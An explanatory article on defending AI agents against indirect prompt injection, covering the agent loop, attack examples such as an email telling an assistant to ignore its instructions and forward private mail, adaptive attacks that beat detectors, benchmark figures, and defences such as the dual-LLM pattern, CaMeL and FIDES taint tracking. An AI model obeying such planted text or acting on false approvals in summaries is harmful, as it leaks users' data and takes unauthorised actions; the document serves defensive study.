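# Hiding Untrusted Text from Decision-Making Stages in AI Pipelines

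## Why hide text from part of an AI system?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as searching a mailbox or sending a message, and receives their results. Much of what an agent reads comes from people other than its user, such as incoming emails, web pages and shared files. Language models cannot reliably tell text they should act on from text they should only read, so anyone who can get an agent to read their text has some chance of controlling it. Security researchers call planting text for this purpose prompt injection. Since 2023 they have developed defences that assume a model may obey hostile text it reads, and therefore keep such text away from the model that chooses the actions.

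### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it tools, which are ordinary software functions, each with a name, a description and a list of arguments. When the model's output is formatted as a request to call a tool, a surrounding program called the controller carries out the call. The controller is conventional code and exercises no judgement.

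*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarise the recent emails on Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. A typical run goes as follows.

1. The controller starts a conversation history with the developer's standing instructions and the user's request.
2. It sends the whole history to the model, along with the list of available tools.
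3. The model returns a tool call: search the mailbox for Project X.
4. The controller runs the search and appends the result, the full text of the matching emails, to the history.
5. It sends the longer history back to the model, which writes a summary and returns a second tool call: send an email, with the manager's address as recipient and the summary as body.
6. The controller sends the email and appends a confirmation. On the next query the model returns a closing message for the user instead of a tool call, and the loop ends.

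If *h* is the history, which contains everything the agent has read so far, and *T* is the list of tools, each query computes *M*(*h*, *T*), and the output is either a tool call or a final answer. Before each query, the software flattens *h* into one string of tokens (word fragments), and the model computes each new token from all the tokens before it. Markers show where the user's message ends and a tool result begins, but they are only more tokens in the string. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the vulnerability to this lack of separation. A conventional program can take different inputs through separate interfaces, but an agent holds all of them in a single context, and nothing enforces a difference in privilege between them. A sentence in the fourth email can therefore change which tool the model calls next, or the recipient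 it fills in, just as a sentence from the user can.

### Prompt injection

Suppose an attacker wrote one of the Project X emails and included a line telling the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and forward the newest private message in the mailbox to an outside address. Step 4 puts that line into the history. If the model follows it at step 5, the next tool call forwards private mail to the attacker. The controller won't block the call, because it is well formed and uses a tool that the user gave the agent. The attacker can do this without breaking into any system, since sending the email requires only the user's address.

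This is the indirect form of the attack, in which the instruction arrives inside content that the agent fetches. The direct form, in which the attacker is the user and types the override, is a different problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes nearly the same inbox attack and notes that the attacker need not pick a victim, since one email sent to a thousand inboxes can work on every agent that summarises it. Such attacks have already happened outside the laboratory. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists incidents in which attackers used prompt injection to reach private code repositories on GitHub, and others in which they extracted data through malicious attachments and email forwarding.

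Older security work distinguishes *control flow* from *data flow*, which helps describe what an injection damages. The control flow of a run is which actions happen, in what order and under what conditions. In this example, the system searches the mailbox and then sends one email. The data flow is which values reach the arguments of those actions. Text from the emails flows into the summary, and the manager's address flows into the recipient field. The forwarding attack changes the control flow because it adds an action that nobody asked for.

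An attacker can also corrupt the values an agent uses without changing its sequence of actions. An email could falsely report that Project X has passed its safety review, and the agent would search, summarise and send as planned, but its message would contain the false claim. The email could also say that the manager has a new address. Kim and colleagues list such malicious data as an attack vector separate from injected instructions, and give attacker-supplied values for financial parameters as one example. Keeping untrusted text from the model that plans the actions protects the control flow much more directly than the data flow, and much of the later research addresses that gap.

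Injections also differ in the harm they cause. An injection can make an agent do something wrong, which is a failure of *integrity*, or reveal something private, which is a failure of *confidentiality*. Forwarding private mail is both, while deleting the Project X folder is only a failure of integrity. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives an example in which an injected instruction makes an email summariser load a web page whose address contains the user's account number. This seemingly harmless action gives the number to whoever runs the site. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected, 30 aimed at integrity and only four at confidentiality, though they note that the confidentiality attacks increasingly work by hijacking the agent's actions.

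### Why training and detection give no guarantee

The most obvious remedies leave the loop as it is. Developers can train the model to ignore instructions in tool results. They can also run a detector, often a second model, over each result and block whatever looks like an injected command. Both measures reduce the number of successful attacks, but it is hard to know by how much when the attacker has studied them.

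In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues argued that most published defences had been tested only against a fixed list of known attack strings or a weak automated search not designed around how the defence worked. They instead adapted their attacks to each defence and spent considerable computing effort on them, using gradient descent, reinforcement learning, random search and human-guided exploration. They got past all twelve recent defences they tested, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks (attempts to make a model produce forbidden content). The attack success rate was above 90% for most of the twelve, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority.

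The result shows that a low score against old attacks is weak evidence about new ones, though it does not show that every future detector will fail. Dongol makes the more general point that a benchmark of known attacks cannot establish that no attack succeeds. An attacker can search privately for one wording that works, while the defender has tested a finite number of wordings and has to hope that the others behave the same way.

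### How well models resist injection in late 2026

Models have improved a great deal since those experiments. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that strong attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, and that rival models did worse. Those figures came from the security company Gray Swan, which has since built a benchmark from a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). *Your AI agent can be compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models in that competition, and that every model failed at least once.

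Anthropic's September 2026 card reports that Claude Fable 5.1 had an attack success rate on the newer benchmark of 0.1% after one attempt and 1.0% after fifteen. The benchmark covers 37 scenarios and draws on 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan chose because they worked on several models. Most of the successful attacks were in tasks where the agent operates a graphical desktop, which had a 4.1% success rate after fifteen attempts. None succeeded in tasks where the agent called tools as the email assistant does. The best model from another company had a rate of 9.2% after fifteen attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in internal tests, up from 96.23%. OpenAI used an automated attacker called GPT-Red in both training and testing, so the figure is most reliable for attacks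 of that kind.

These rates are good enough that relying on the failure rates of 2025 would be misleading, but they also change with the attacks used. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 2.0% attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 after fifteen attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, and 0% across 129 browser scenarios. The September card reports 4.8% for the same model after fifteen attempts. Between the two reports, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic changed the set-up so that an older model answers some of the blocked requests. The larger set of attacks is the more likely cause of the rise, though the published figures do not separate the effects of the two changes.

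The gap is larger when the attacker adapts. To test coding agents, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts per scenario against newer models. The table shows how the attacker performed with and without Anthropic's probes, which are detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them.

| Model, with extended reasoning | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios breached, no probes | Scenarios breached, with probes |
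|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 beats Opus 5 clearly on the fixed benchmark and loses to it here. Anthropic rightly describes this test as generous to the attacker, who practised on the very scenarios in the test. A real attacker seldom knows the target's set-up, and repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. Even so, with both training and detection in place, a persistent attacker breached almost half the scenarios at least once. (Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, in November, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed its system card.)

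A failure rate of one in a thousand may be acceptable to someone who lets an assistant tidy a personal inbox. But if an attacker sends an attack with that success rate to a hundred thousand inboxes managed by agents, it will compromise about a hundred of them.

### Limiting what a fooled model can affect

The alternative is to assume that some email will fool the reading model, and to design the system so that a fooled model can do little harm.

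*Privilege separation* is a well-known precedent from operating-system security. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Niels Provos, Markus Friedl and Peter Honeyman, 2003) describes the technique and applies it to OpenSSH, the software through which people log in to remote computers. A login server needs full administrative rights to check credentials and start sessions for any user, but it also has to process data from any stranger who connects. When one program did both jobs, a single bug in the data-handling code could give a stranger control of the whole machine. The paper splits the program into an unprivileged process, which handles the network traffic, and a small privileged process, the monitor, which does the few things that need administrative rights. The unprivileged process can only send the monitor requests from a short fixed list, such as a request to check a password, and the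 monitor refuses any request that does not belong to the current stage of the login. An attacker who finds a bug in the network code can still take over the unprivileged process, but can use administrative rights only through those few requests.

In the email assistant, one model, the reader, processes the emails but has no tools, while another plans the actions without seeing the emails. The plan, based only on the user's request, is to search for Project X, have the reader summarise the results, and send the summary to the manager. The reader sees the attacker's line and may well follow it, but it can't forward mail without tools. It can still write a false or malicious summary, which may then be sent to the manager.

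The analogy with OpenSSH is weaker in one respect, because an agent often has to find out what a document says before it can decide what to do. The two halves of a login server need to exchange only a few rigid messages, since checking a password requires only a yes or a no. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The planner can't choose the right actions without learning something about the list, and an attacker may have written the text it learns.

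### Measuring the trade: AgentDojo

Separation can stop legitimate tasks as well as attacks, so researchers need to measure both effects. Most use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates four environments: an office workspace with email, calendar and files, a Slack messaging account, a travel booking service and a bank. Together these contain 97 user tasks, which are ordinary requests like the one in the email example. Each environment also has injection tasks, which are goals an attacker might have, such as sending money to a particular account. The original release paired every user task with every injection task in the same environment, producing 629 test cases. In each case, the benchmark puts the attacker's text where a third party could plausibly have written it, such as in the body of an email the agent has to read.

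Ordinary code, rather than a language model, scores the agent by checking its actions and the state of the simulated environment afterwards. *Utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks. *Utility under attack* is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. The *attack success rate* is the share in which it reaches the attacker's goal. Neither utility nor attack success means much alone, because an agent that refuses every tool call would block every attack but also fail the user's tasks.

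AgentDojo includes stock attack wordings, and researchers can add their own, so an attack success rate of zero means only that the wordings used in that experiment failed. Wang and colleagues object that existing benchmarks concentrate on tasks that the user's prompt specifies in full. A defence that hides tool results from the planner loses little on such tasks, so its utility score can be higher than it would be on tasks where the next step depends on what the agent finds.

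## How can an agent act on text its planner never reads?

A model can direct work on an email without reading it if another program stores the text and the model refers to it by name. In April 2023, the software developer Simon Willison proposed an assistant that works this way in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. According to Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), most defences that restrict the system instead of training the model use some version of this split.

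Willison's design uses the planner and the tool-less reader from the email example. He calls them the privileged and quarantined models, and advises assuming that the quarantined model could "go rogue at any moment". The controller runs both models and stores every value that the tools and the quarantined model return.

The controller gives each stored value a name, called an opaque variable. The planner can pass this name to a tool or to the reader but cannot look up the text behind it.

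### Tracing the Project X request

In Willison's example, the assistant shows the user a summary of their latest email. The table below adapts this example to the Project X request, assuming the user typed the manager's address. The search finds four emails, one of which contains the attacker's line about forwarding the newest private message.

| Event | What the planner's history gains | What the reader receives | What the controller holds |
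|---|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | The request and the list of tools | Nothing | Nothing yet |
| The planner calls the mailbox search and names the result `$EMAILS` | Its own call and "search complete" | Nothing | `$EMAILS`: the full text of all four emails |
| The planner calls the reader with the instruction "summarise `$EMAILS`" and names the result `$SUMMARY` | Its own call | The instruction, with the four emails in place of the name | `$EMAILS` |
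| The reader returns its text | "Summary complete" | Nothing more | `$EMAILS` and `$SUMMARY` |
| The planner calls the email tool with the manager's address and `$SUMMARY` as the body | Its own call and "email sent" | Nothing | Both values; it puts the text of `$SUMMARY` into the outgoing message |
| The planner writes a closing message | That message | Nothing | Both values, in case the planner wants to display one |

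In the third row, the attacker's line reaches the reader, which may well follow it. Suppose the reader returns a correctly formatted request to forward the private message. The controller looks for tool calls only in the planner's output, so it treats the request as text and stores it as `$SUMMARY`. The manager then receives an email containing the request, but the private message isn't forwarded.

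In the ordinary loop, the planner's next call depends on a history *h* that contains the emails. Here *h* contains only the request, the planner's own calls and a few fixed status messages, so a harmless mailbox and a hostile one produce the same *h*. The attacker's wording therefore can't affect which tool the planner calls next. This holds only if the status messages are fixed. If the controller reported the search by listing the subject lines, an attacker could put the instruction in one. Willison's main worry about building on the pattern was mistakes like this, because a single one makes all the other precautions useless.

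Dongol makes the same point formally. In his model of the pattern, an attacked agent and an unattacked one run the same plan and differ only in the answers that the reader returns. An injection cannot add a tool call, but it can make the reader return a wrong answer, which the plan then uses.

### Why the planner may not read the summary

Willison's central rule is that the reader's unfiltered output must never reach the planner, so the planner must not read `$SUMMARY`. This applies even though the summary is short, a model wrote it, and the planner could make better decisions with access to the emails' contents.

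A summary of hostile text can itself be hostile. An attacker who controls the reader can make it write a normal summary followed by a note that the user also wants the newest private message forwarded. Once that note is in the planner's history, the planner is in the same position as the undefended agent, except that the instruction now appears to come from another part of the system. Willison gives the same warning about any chain of prompts in which one model's output becomes another's input.

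Telling the reader to remove anything that looks like an instruction can also fail. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) includes an attack that got past a sanitising model of this kind, which the researchers built on GPT-4o.

A summary can also mislead the next model when nobody is attacking. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) studied agents that run out of room for their history and hand the work to a fresh copy of the model through a written summary. When the summary contained a planted sentence falsely saying that an action had been approved, the next copy took that action in 53 of 142 runs, compared with one when neutral filler replaced the sentence. The models also wrote some false approvals themselves. Replacing those cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, but only from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. Invented restrictions had a much less consistent effect.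 The study used small open models, and stronger ones may be less easily misled by their notes, but a planner that reads a free-text summary takes the same kind of risk, with an attacker helping to write the summary.

Willison allows one exception, for when the reader sorts text into a fixed set of categories. The controller can check that the output is exactly one of those categories before passing it on. An attacker may get an email put into the wrong category but can't add any words to what is passed on.

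None of this protects the person who reads the summary. If the controller displays an injected image whose web address contains private data, loading the image sends the data to the attacker. Willison would restrict links and images to approved addresses. A hijacked reader model could also try to persuade the user to paste an encoded block of private data into a website, in Willison's example by promising a funny picture of a monkey. The planner also reads whatever the user types, so a user who pastes an attacker's text into the request gives it directly to the planner. Willison published the design because he knew of nothing better, though he called it "pretty bad" for making assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

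### Six patterns for hiding text

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (June 2025) included Willison's design among the six patterns in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They doubt that anyone can secure a general-purpose agent with current models, so each pattern limits what the agent can do in order to protect it. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a consequential action. In a blog post of the same title about the paper, Willison (2025) writes more bluntly that anyone who gets text into a prompt should be treated as controlling everything the model then outputs, including tool calls.

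The *action selector* never shows the model tool results. The model translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions, and the result goes directly to the user. This works for a customer-service chatbot that can fetch a link to the last order or open the page for changing a password. It is a poor fit for the Project X request, because the assistant could open the search results for the user but couldn't summarise them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues see the same problem in a desktop assistant that finds and sorts files. Developers would have to write most of the useful behaviour into the predefined commands, and the model's ability to search by meaning would go mostly unused.

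*Plan-then-execute* hides untrusted text only until the model has committed to a list of tool calls. After that, the model may read results and use them to fill in blanks in the planned calls, but the controller runs only the calls on the list. If the user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then write an email to the boss's address, with the body left blank. An injection in a calendar entry can change the body but can't add a third action.

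The pattern suits tasks whose steps the planner can set in advance, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that covers most email and calendar work. Even these plans need some flexibility. For example, a plan to tell a user's regular collaborators about a holiday must allow for an unknown number of messages. A short list of harmless tools can also be enough for an attacker. An injection could make an agent that can only search for and move files find sensitive documents and put them on a public network drive.

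*Map-reduce*, named after a method of distributed computing, processes each document separately and hides its text from the stage that acts. To find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department, the controller starts a separate reader for each file, and each reader returns only a yes or a no. The next stage, which uses those answers, can be ordinary code, or a model with tools if the controller checks that the answers contain no free text. An attacker can get a malicious file marked as an invoice, but could do the same by sending a real invoice. The protection fails if the model that writes the final email opens the files instead of just attaching them.

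Using a separate reader for each item suits jobs that involve judging many items individually, such as screening CVs or product reviews. If one model reads all the CVs together, an applicant can hide a line in their CV telling the model to ignore everyone who worked at a certain company. If each CV has its own reader, that line can only affect the applicant's own score.

The more general *dual-LLM* pattern hides untrusted text from the planner for the whole run, but lets the planner pass values between tools and further readers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a CV assistant that has to explain its ranking. The planner writes a sentence with gaps for a name and a number of years, and a small program that subtracts one candidate's experience from another's. Readers extract the two figures, the program subtracts them, and the planner never sees the result. An applicant can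 still lie about their experience, or include instructions in their CV that make the reader report a false figure.

The pattern suits tasks in which the planner moves or transforms content without needing to know what it says. Jacob and colleagues give email summaries as a good fit and bug fixing as a bad one. A planner that can't read the bug reports has to guess which of perhaps thousands of files is broken. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could read outside documentation only after a reader has converted it to a strict format, for instance with function names of at most 30 characters. Willison isn't sure that is strict enough, and gives `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()` as an example of a name that might still cause havoc.

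In *code-then-execute*, the planner writes a complete program before any untrusted text arrives, and an interpreter then runs it. The program can include conditions, loops, and calls to tools and readers, so it can express plans that a simple list can't. A booking assistant's program, for example, could have a reader rate every hotel in the search results and then book the highest-rated one. The planner never reads the hotel descriptions, but an injection in one of them can still distort that hotel's rating.

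*Context minimisation*, by contrast, hides the user's own text. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount. The model first turns the message into a database query. The system then deletes the message from the model's context, so the model doesn't see the discount instruction when it writes up the results.

This pattern suits public chatbots whose operators don't trust the people typing. In a medical version, the system removes the patient's message before the model explains the doctor's diagnosis. A stricter variant also removes the model's own summary of the symptoms, because the patient's words could have influenced it. Willison found the pattern slightly confusing, but concluded that it works if the retrieved data can't include any of the original text.

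Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider plan-then-execute, code-then-execute and the dual-LLM pattern for an email assistant, and find that with all three an attacker can still influence the contents of a message the user asked for. A hijacked reader could hide private data in a reply using characters that don't print. It could also write a new injection for whoever receives the message next. If the manager in the Project X example also has an assistant, that assistant receives the summary as untrusted text, even though it came from a trusted colleague.

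### When the attacker chooses the recipient

In the traced example, the user supplied the manager's address. The plain dual-LLM pattern is much weaker when the address has to come from the untrusted text.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) says he learned of this flaw from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues. For example, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. The planner tells the agent to find the notes, have the reader extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it. An attacker who can write in the notes gets the reader to return a different address. The agent then makes every call the planner chose, in the right order, but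 sends the document to the attacker.

A correct address is not enough to prevent a leak either. Dongol describes a plan that gives the reader a user's private notes and an email from the attacker, asks for a reply to the email, and sends it. The reader is supposed to base the reply on the email alone. If it is hijacked, it quotes the notes in the reply, and the plan sends them to the attacker, who is the person the user meant to answer.

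In both cases the control flow is intact and the damage comes through the data flow. The planner can't detect the problem because it receives only a variable name. To catch it, the system has to track information the planner lacks about where each value came from and who is allowed to have it.

### CaMeL: a program and an interpreter

Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", to keep that record. It is the main example of code-then-execute. The planner reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted version of Python, which the designers chose because language models already write Python well. Suppose the user asks for the Project X summary to go to the project lead, whose address is somewhere in the emails. The program might look like this:

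```
emails  = search_mailbox("Project X")
summary = ask_reader("Summarise these emails", emails, Text)
lead    = ask_reader("Find the project lead's address", emails, EmailAddress)
send_email(to=lead, subject="Project X", body=summary)
```

The planner finishes its work before the first line of the program runs. CaMeL's own interpreter then parses the program and evaluates its parts one at a time, calling tools and the quarantined reader where the program requires them. It also gives every value tags, which the designers call capabilities. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which presents an extension built on CaMeL's code, describes two kinds of tag: sources, which record where a value came from, and readers, which record who may see it.

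After the first line runs, `emails` carries a tag showing that it came from the mailbox. `summary` and `lead` inherit the tag because the reader computed them from `emails`. The reader can't remove the tag, since the interpreter sets it and the reader only supplies the value.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy check, an ordinary Python function that receives the tool's name, its arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call and gives a reason. In the example Willison discusses, the agent may always fetch email, so the search goes ahead. It may send email without asking only if the recipient is trusted. At the program's last line, the check finds that `lead` came from emails that anyone could have sent. Unless the user's policies already accept the address, the agent asks the user before sending. If the user had typed the address into the request, the planner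 would have copied it into the program, and its origin would have been the user.

The protection against this attack comes from the record of where the address originated. The `EmailAddress` type in the third line forces the reader to return a well-formed address instead of a paragraph, but it doesn't stop the attack because the attacker's address is also well formed.

If a policy checks only the recipient, the summary's false claim about the safety review is still sent once the user approves that recipient. A policy can also compare the readers tag on the body with the recipient, which prevents a confidential document from going to someone who shouldn't have it, but no tag shows whether a sentence is true.

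### What CaMeL asks of the planner and the user

CaMeL's planner has to anticipate everything in advance because it can't revise its plan later. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) measured the programs that CaMeL wrote for AgentDojo tasks. The programs averaged about 52 lines, with five tool calls and four conditional branches, so the planner didn't have to anticipate much for these tasks. Foerster and colleagues contrast CaMeL with Costa and colleagues' FIDES, whose planner writes one step at a time, using hidden values. Neither approach helps when the untrusted text itself specifies what to do, as in Costa and colleagues' to-do example.

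Because the planner writes the whole program first, other software can inspect it before it runs. CaMeL itself checks policies only when each tool is called. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose policy requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If the planner omits the approval step, CaMeL may run a long and expensive analysis and then refuse the final action. Their extension converts the program into a simplified model of all the paths it could take, and checks those paths before any tool runs. When it finds a violation, it sends the offending path back to the planner as feedback for a second attempt. This doesn't break Willison's rule, because the agent has not yet fetched any untrusted text. Because the model simplifies loops, the check will sometimes reject a safe program.

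Willison points out that the split may also help with privacy. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so the reader can be a small model on the user's own computer while a large commercial model does the planning. The company that runs the planner would then see the user's request but none of the emails.

Garby, Gordon and Sands ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). They object that CaMeL builds the division between planner and reader permanently into the architecture, and they would have each program set up the division only when needed. In their programming language, a program can copy a conversation with a model, use the copy for one job and then discard it, or start again from an empty conversation. A program could open an isolated conversation to read an email and close it afterwards, while the labels on values prevent anything untrusted from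 reaching a sensitive action. The dual-LLM pattern is then one of many arrangements a programmer could choose.

A larger difficulty is writing the policies. Foerster and colleagues note that this takes expert knowledge of each application and that no method exists for deriving policies automatically. When a policy can't settle a case, CaMeL asks the user. In 2023 Willison dismissed routine approval requests because he expected people to click "OK" as fast as they could. CaMeL should ask less often, since it doesn't need to ask about calls whose values have an acceptable origin, but its designers acknowledge that users may still tire of the questions.

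Strict rules also block legitimate work. Dongol adds CaMeL-style tags to his example of the private notes. The interpreter marks the notes and any reply computed from them as private, and the policy check blocks private values from going to the outside correspondent. This stops the hijacked reply that quotes the notes, but it also stops the legitimate reply, because the reader had access to the notes when it wrote that one too.

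## How does taint tracking decide what an agent may do?

CaMeL's tags are a form of taint tracking, in which a program labels values and passes the labels on to anything it computes from those values. The underlying theory dates to 1976, when Denning observed in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* that most access controls of the time restricted which files a program could open but not where the contents went next. A program with permission to read a secret file and write to a public one could therefore copy the first into the second. Denning proposed labelling the information itself and restricting how it could move from one label to another.

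### How labels combine

In this theory, *A* ⊑ *B* means that information labelled *A* may flow to a place labelled *B*. The *join* of two labels, written *A* ⊔ *B*, is the least restrictive label that both may flow to. A value computed from two inputs takes the join of their labels, whatever the computation does. A finite set of labels with a lowest member and a join for every pair forms a lattice.

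The simplest lattice for confidentiality has two labels, with public ⊑ secret. Public information may go into a secret file, but secret information may not go into a public one, and a document that combines the two is secret. For integrity, the order is trusted ⊑ untrusted, because trusted data may go anywhere that accepts untrusted data, but not the reverse. An agent needs both kinds of label, so each value carries a pair, and the system joins each kind separately when it combines values. If an agent combines a trusted secret report with an untrusted public web page, the result is untrusted and secret, which is more restricted than either source.

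Labels can also list people. Costa and colleagues give the example of one document that A, B and C may read and another that B, C and D may read. A text that draws on both may go only to B and C, because they alone may read both documents. The join is the intersection of the two groups, {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}, and adding sources can shrink it but never enlarge it. For integrity, a label can list the people who could have written a value. The join is then the union, {A, B, C, D}, since any of the four might have contributed to the combined text.

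Denning derived the lattice by requiring the rules to be consistent. If they let a program copy *a* to *b* and then *b* to *c*, they must also let it copy *a* directly to *c*. Otherwise someone could disguise a forbidden transfer as two permitted ones. A sequence of operations is therefore secure if each operation is, so a system can check an agent's tool calls one at a time.

### How FIDES checks a tool call

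Costa and colleagues, all at Microsoft, applied this theory to agents in FIDES. They began by adding labels to the ordinary agent loop:

1. The controller labels the developer's instructions and the user's request as trusted and public.
2. Each tool labels the data it reads. A search of the public web returns untrusted public data, for example, while a search of a company database returns trusted confidential data. One label can cover the whole result, or each field can have its own.
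3. The controller keeps a label for the conversation history, equal to the join of the labels of everything in it.
4. When the model responds, its response takes the label of the history it read. If the response is a tool call, both the choice of tool and the arguments the model wrote carry that label.
5. Before running the call, the controller applies a policy check to these labels, and refuses the call if the check fails.
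6. If the call goes ahead, its result takes the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool read.

Taint tracking applies two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action, such as sending an email or making a payment, only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted. The second protects confidentiality by allowing a tool to send a value through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may read the value. For example, a text labelled {B, C}, which only B and C may read, can go into a group chat between them but not into one that includes A.

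The confidentiality policy alone doesn't prevent prompt injection. An attacker could still make the agent delete a folder, but not send a value to anyone its label doesn't allow. The first policy alone lets the agent send out confidential data, but only through a call that no untrusted text influenced, which Costa and colleagues assume is intentional. Neither check relies on a model's judgment, so the same labels always produce the same decision.

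The decisions are only as good as the labels that the tools attach. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, point out that company mail servers already mark outside messages as external, and that a system can give unlabelled documents the most restrictive label. Costa and colleagues suggest treating an email's sender and recipients as the people who may read it, and trusting the sender's address if the mail server has authenticated it. In their own experiments, however, they assigned integrity labels by marking a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it. This gives a clean test of the mechanism, but a real defender doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

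### Why one email blocks every later action

Suppose an agent uses these labels but still reads tool results directly. In the Project X example, the user's request is trusted, so the agent may search the mailbox. The search returns emails that outsiders could have written. Adding these emails to the history makes the history's label untrusted, and the model's next call inherits that label. The first policy then blocks the agent from sending the summary to the manager.

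The same policy stops the injected call that forwards private mail. The two calls have the same integrity label, so the controller cannot allow one and refuse the other. It would refuse the summary even if all four emails were harmless. The refusals continue after this task, because a join never moves back down the lattice. If the user next asks the agent to book a meeting room, the emails are still in the history and the policy blocks the booking too.

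FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted data out of the history. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each field with the label of the history. If adding the field would raise the history's label, FIDES stores the value and its label in an opaque variable. Unlike Willison's design, which hides every result, FIDES hides only the fields that would restrict later calls. For a list of emails, the planner might receive server timestamps alongside variable names such as `#read_emails_0.subject`.

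The table compares the integrity labels in the two designs, assuming a policy that accepts untrusted text in the body of an email.

| Event | Basic agent's history | FIDES planner's history | Values FIDES hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | Trusted | Trusted | None |
| The mailbox search returns four emails | Untrusted | Trusted | Subjects and bodies, untrusted |
| A model summarises the emails | Untrusted | Trusted | The summary too, untrusted |
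| The agent tries to email the manager | Untrusted, so the policy refuses the call | Trusted, so the policy allows the call | The controller inserts the summary as the body |

When the planner uses a variable as an argument, the controller substitutes the stored value just before the policy check, and the value keeps its own label. A trusted call can therefore have an untrusted argument. Here the choice of tool and the manager's address are trusted, but the email body isn't. The strict version of the first policy would block this call because it requires every argument to be trusted. Separate labels let a developer write a rule that requires only the call and the recipient to be trusted. The attacker may then alter the summary, but can't make the agent send an extra email or change who receives this one.

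Confidentiality labels can still block actions the user requested. Suppose four colleagues wrote the emails and each sent theirs only to the user. If only an email's sender and recipients may read it, only the user may read a summary of all four. The second policy would therefore block sending the summary to the manager, as the user asked. A developer could drop that policy and rely on the narrower rule about trusted calls and recipients, but this would also permit the leak of private notes in Dongol's example.

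The planner can also ask to see a hidden value, but the history then takes on that value's label. (FIDES can instead give the planner a short typed answer, such as yes or no, which a policy may treat more leniently.) How much an agent can still do therefore depends partly on how careful its planner is. In one failed Slack task in AgentDojo, GPT-4o fetched the list of channels even though the user had already named the right one, and the result made the history untrusted.

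The original labels also matter, as a banking task shows. The user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner could see amounts and dates, which were labeled trusted, but not an untrusted transaction's description. It judged a large transaction suspicious and changed the password without seeing the description. This broke no policy. But anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount as well as the description, so an attacker might be able to trigger the password change through the amount, even though it is labeled trusted.

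Girrens and Wang (2026) compare this approach with CaMeL's in *SPA*. CaMeL's separate policies for each tool can express conditions that a simple comparison of labels can't. But the protection depends on someone writing every policy correctly and completely, whereas a lattice applies one uniform rule. FIDES is also limited, because its labels follow values but don't cover what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of calls.

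### Tracking influence through a model

FIDES assumes that a model's response depends on everything in its history. Ordinary code rarely needs such a cautious assumption, because program analysis can show that a line adding two numbers depends only on those numbers. A language model's code doesn't show which parts of the input affected the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes label propagation through models as an open problem and argues that, for now, a system can only assume that the output carries the labels of all the inputs.

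This rule never misses a flow from an input to an output, but it causes *label creep*, in which restrictive labels spread to outputs that don't depend on the restricted data. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, uses the rule despite this drawback. It joins the labels of all inputs to a command and applies the result to every output, whether or not each input affected it.

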